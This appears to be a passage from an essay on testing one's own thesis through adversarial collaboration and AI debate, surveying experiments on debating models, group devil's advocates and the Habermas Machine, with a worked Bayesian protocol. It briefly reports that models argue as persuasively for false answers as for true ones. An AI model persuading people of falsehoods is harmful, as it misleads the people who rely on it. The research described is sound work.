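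In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers. The average estimate was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for feminist bank tellers with either wording, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed leaving out the teachers, and with the new wording the estimates were 21 and 22, as he had predicted, although the old wording still gave 30. Kahneman proposed adding several other categories instead, and the error returned, with estimates of 14 and 23. Each man was right in the experiment he had designed. If they had worked separately, each could have published his own experiment as confirmation.

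Kahneman called Hertwig's result "a complete surprise" and accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. But they wrote separate discussions of the results, and the paper states that they still disagree. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the experiments and found no support for the ambiguity explanation (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*).

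Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol from this experience. Each side names results that would change its mind at least partly, and states in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that neither side can later misremember them. After the first study, each side may propose one more. The arbiter also controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) credits Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with a similar earlier collaboration.

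### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger collaboration that tested two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself, and the theory's supporters expect to find that network mainly towards the back of the brain.

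Consciousness research had a serious problem with selected evidence. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* describes a 2022 paper showing that a study's design alone predicted which theory it would support. In the adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions, the criteria for passing and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

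Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they did not. Some other predictions succeeded. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and published their interpretation alongside one from each side.

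According to Monash Lens, Kahneman had told the team not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. He seems to have been largely right, although neither this collaboration nor the one about Linda reported how confident its participants were before and after. The New York Times (2025) quotes Hakwan Lau, a critic of the project with his own theory, as doubting that the challenges "have done anything to the theories". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the newspaper that the best to hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

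The tests may also have missed the cruxes. Ferrante and colleagues tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, and acknowledge that theorists could revise the location while keeping the mathematical or computational core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration, warns that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to peripheral predictions. An author who chooses her own cruxes can make the same mistake by picking claims she could give up without changing her conclusion.

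### Two models and a judge

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who usually knows less than they do decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues review later research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), and report that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no private information. An essayist is closer to this second case, because she can read the same literature as the models.

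*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 judges who, like an author with a preferred conclusion, already had opinions. Half accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true and rated their confidence. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. All the models could cite reference sources. After three rounds, the judges answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the adviser.

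The table separates judges who were right at first from those who were wrong. The ranges for debate cover three levels of initial confidence.

| What the judge heard | Right at first and stayed right | Wrong at first and became right |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser defending the judge's answer | 89.6% | 18.9% |
| An adviser attacking the judge's answer | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| Two debaters | 80–88% | 33–62% |

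An assistant that takes the author's side usually leaves her mistakes uncorrected, while one that attacks her view may correct more of them but also talk her out of correct views. Debate seems a reasonable compromise when she doesn't know whether she is right. But it corrected the smallest share of mistakes, 33 per cent, among judges who had been at least 70 per cent confident, as most committed authors probably are.

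Rahman and colleagues also measured something close to entrenchment. Among mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent with an adviser and 9.9 per cent with debate.

Carro and colleagues found a similar advantage on little-known scientific developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Groups did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when their members voted separately and the researchers weighted each vote by the member's confidence. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy hardly changed during the discussion.

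Debate had mixed results when models acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic. Hearing both sides did not correct these judges, which were right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards.

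All these questions had answers that the researchers could check, unlike the question of whether citizens have a right to abstain.

### A devil's advocate in a group

A model can also challenge a decision that a group is about to make. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had facts the others lacked, and each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

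Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate by arguing for a neglected candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it sent that type of message, either to the whole group or privately to one member. The devil's advocate score rose when people agreed quickly without raising objections. GPT-5 wasn't told which candidate was best.

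All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with a model and 32.6 per cent of those without. Groups with a model also disclosed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. But Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of message together, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. Groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a choice counted as correct only if every member voted for the best candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement.

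For an essayist, this design's best feature is that the model intervenes without anyone asking for an objection. But unlike these groups, an author who already knows the standard objections has no hidden facts to uncover.

A devil's advocate can also help people who already disagree with the group. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another, however, thought it was better to save the effort and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

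### Statements that opponents will accept

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for common ground instead of arguing for a side. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

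1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The members rank these statements, then privately criticise the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those and choose between the original winner and the new one.

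People preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the group of participants. To check that people didn't simply like whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues had the machine revise some statements without access to the criticisms. People ranked these below the revisions that used their criticisms. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

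This is the closest evidence that a model can use an opponent's corrections to state a view the opponent will accept. But a group statement isn't a steelman, because everyone may endorse it only because it leaves out what they disagree about. A group discussing compulsory voting might all endorse the statement that voting should be easy, which doesn't address whether to fine people who don't vote. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, even on Habermas's own theory.

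An author could avoid much of this problem by asking her opponent whether a joint statement gives his view as he would defend it, rather than whether he can endorse it. The machine's bias after criticism might even help her. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's revised statements tended to give minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

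### A record of premises and objections

An author may soon forget the text of a debate or group statement, but Pensatura, the philosophical system that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros, saves its work permanently so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. When a user gives it a philosophical question, it has AI examine sources, develop arguments and look for objections, and then puts together an answer.

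Each argument in the record has premises, a conclusion and a *support claim*, which states how the premises support the conclusion. People can object to the support claim separately. For compulsory voting, an entry might look like this:

- **Premise:** Poorer citizens vote less often than richer ones.
- **Conclusion:** Compulsory voting would make policy serve poorer citizens better.
- **Support claim:** Politicians pay more attention to groups that vote, and compulsory voting would bring more poor citizens to the polls.
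- **Objection to the support claim:** Politicians may respond to donors and organised groups more than to turnout.

The author can't answer this objection with better turnout figures, because the objection doesn't dispute the premise. In an essay, she might offer them anyway without noticing that she had changed the subject. The record also separates what a philosopher argued from later improvements, which makes it harder to credit an opponent with a view that a model invented.

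Clay calls Pensatura a working prototype and is asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success. Unlike debate and the Habermas Machine, it has no experimental results. A record also can't ensure that an author gives an objection enough weight, and she might treat a long list of answered objections as proof that she has answered them well.

### A protocol for one author

An author can combine the most useful parts of these designs without a consortium. She needs two models, a few judges and about an hour of an opponent's time:

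1. Before consulting a model, she writes down her confidence in the thesis, her cruxes, and how much each crux would change her mind.
2. She and the opponent choose a list of sources. One model builds the case for her thesis from the list, and a separate model builds the case against.
3. The opponent corrects the case against until he accepts it as his own view.
4. Judges who don't know which side she is on read both cases and rule on each crux.
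5. She writes down her new confidence and compares it with what her first figures imply.

Suppose an author is 70 per cent confident that the state should make voting compulsory, and has three cruxes: that higher turnout among poorer citizens changes policy in their favour, that a fine with exemptions would cost them less than they gain, and that the law would not violate a right to abstain.

She is 80 per cent sure that turnout changes policy. If that turned out to be false, she would be only 30 per cent confident in her thesis. Her overall confidence in the thesis is 70 per cent, so it must be 80 per cent if the claim about policy is true (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70). Proof of the claim should therefore raise her confidence by only 10 points, while disproof should lower it by 40.

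The author and her opponent each choose five studies of turnout and policy, and the two models write their cases. The opponent complains that the opposing case treats abstention as a matter of convenience, when his point is that refusing to vote can be a political statement. The model rewrites the passage and he accepts it. He may also add a crux that she left out, which makes it harder for her to choose only claims she could give up without changing her conclusion.

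Three judges then read the cases, some with hers first and some with his. Each rules privately and rates their own confidence, and she weights the votes by those ratings. Suppose they rule that turnout does not change policy, and that such a panel is right 70 per cent of the time, about as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges were after a debate. Her confidence in the crux should then fall from 80 to 63 per cent, or 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), and her confidence in the thesis from 70 to 62 per cent. A ruling in her favour would raise her confidence in the thesis to 75 per cent.

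By her own figures, she is 8 points too confident if she stays at 70 per cent after an unfavourable ruling, and 10 points too confident if she rises to 85 after a favourable one. These calculations assume the other cruxes are unchanged, and she would have to make a similar estimate for each of them.

The ruling on the right to abstain deserves less weight, since nobody knows how accurate judges are on such a question. If they were right 55 per cent of the time, an unfavourable ruling would lower her confidence in that crux from 80 to 77 per cent. She will probably learn more about a moral crux from the opponent's corrections than from the vote.

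The steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down confidence and cruxes | Mellers and colleagues recommend naming in advance the results that would change one's mind, but did not test this on lone authors |
| Have two models build opposing cases | Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgements of factual claims, using copies of one model |
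| Have an opponent correct the steelman | Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred statements revised after their criticisms, but these were group statements |
| Use judges who don't know the author's side | Good evidence that such cues affect models; debate has helped human judges more reliably than AI ones |
| Record the change in confidence | Experiments measure entrenchment in roughly this way; nobody has shown that keeping the record reduces it |

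No published experiment seems to have tested all five steps together, or any of them on authors defending a thesis they care about.

### An opponent with nothing at stake

A sceptic could object that the model arguing against the author isn't a real opponent. It has much the same training as the assistant that helped her write the essay, it loses nothing if she wins, and she can end the argument by closing the window. Defenders can reply that most authors have no willing opponent. Nobody seems to have counted how many authors have one, but even Kaufman, who objects to philosophers replacing colleagues with chatbots, makes an allowance for those in small departments.

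Debate can be useful even between models with the same training. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model and still helped human judges. But the researchers had supplied both positions. An essayist also has to worry about objections that the debate misses because neither model raises them.

Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three AI judges, some made up of copies of one model and some of different models. In single-model panels, a judge in the minority changed its answer more often when it was right (25.8 per cent) than when it was wrong (17.7 per cent). In mixed panels, a minority judge changed its answer in 18.7 per cent of cases when it was right and 25.8 per cent when it was wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but did not improve that of single-model panels. The judges in mixed panels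 also had different personas, so different training may not explain the whole benefit. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so the protocol has the opponent choose half of the sources.

A model's lack of a stake is partly an advantage. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which assigned devil's advocates struggled to argue for points they didn't believe. Models seem to have less difficulty, since Jones and colleagues found them as persuasive for false answers as for true ones when people were unsure. In one of their experiments, arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. A vigorous case from a model is therefore little evidence that its objection is good. If a philosopher has defended the right to abstain for ten years, that is at least some evidence that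 the objection deserves an answer. He is also likely to reply when the author publishes her argument, and on Mercier and Sperber's theory, people look hardest for arguments when they want to win.

Authors can dismiss human opponents too, as Kahneman expected the consciousness researchers to do. His protocol with Mellers and Hertwig relies on an arbiter who keeps the predictions and controls the data. The author can copy this by sending her cruxes and starting confidence to a colleague before she consults the models, and by publishing the rulings with her essay so that readers can see any she rejects.

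The reply about willing opponents is also weaker than it looks, because the protocol doesn't require a co-author. Someone who would never spend months on a joint paper may agree to read a two-page attempt to state his view. If nobody will, the author can compare the steelman with an opponent's published work, but she will have to catch any misreading herself. Simulated debate is probably a fair substitute for an opponent when the question is whether turnout changes policy, because the judges can check the studies. It is still better than no opposition when the question is whether people have a right to abstain, but an author who knows someone who believes in that right should ask them first.
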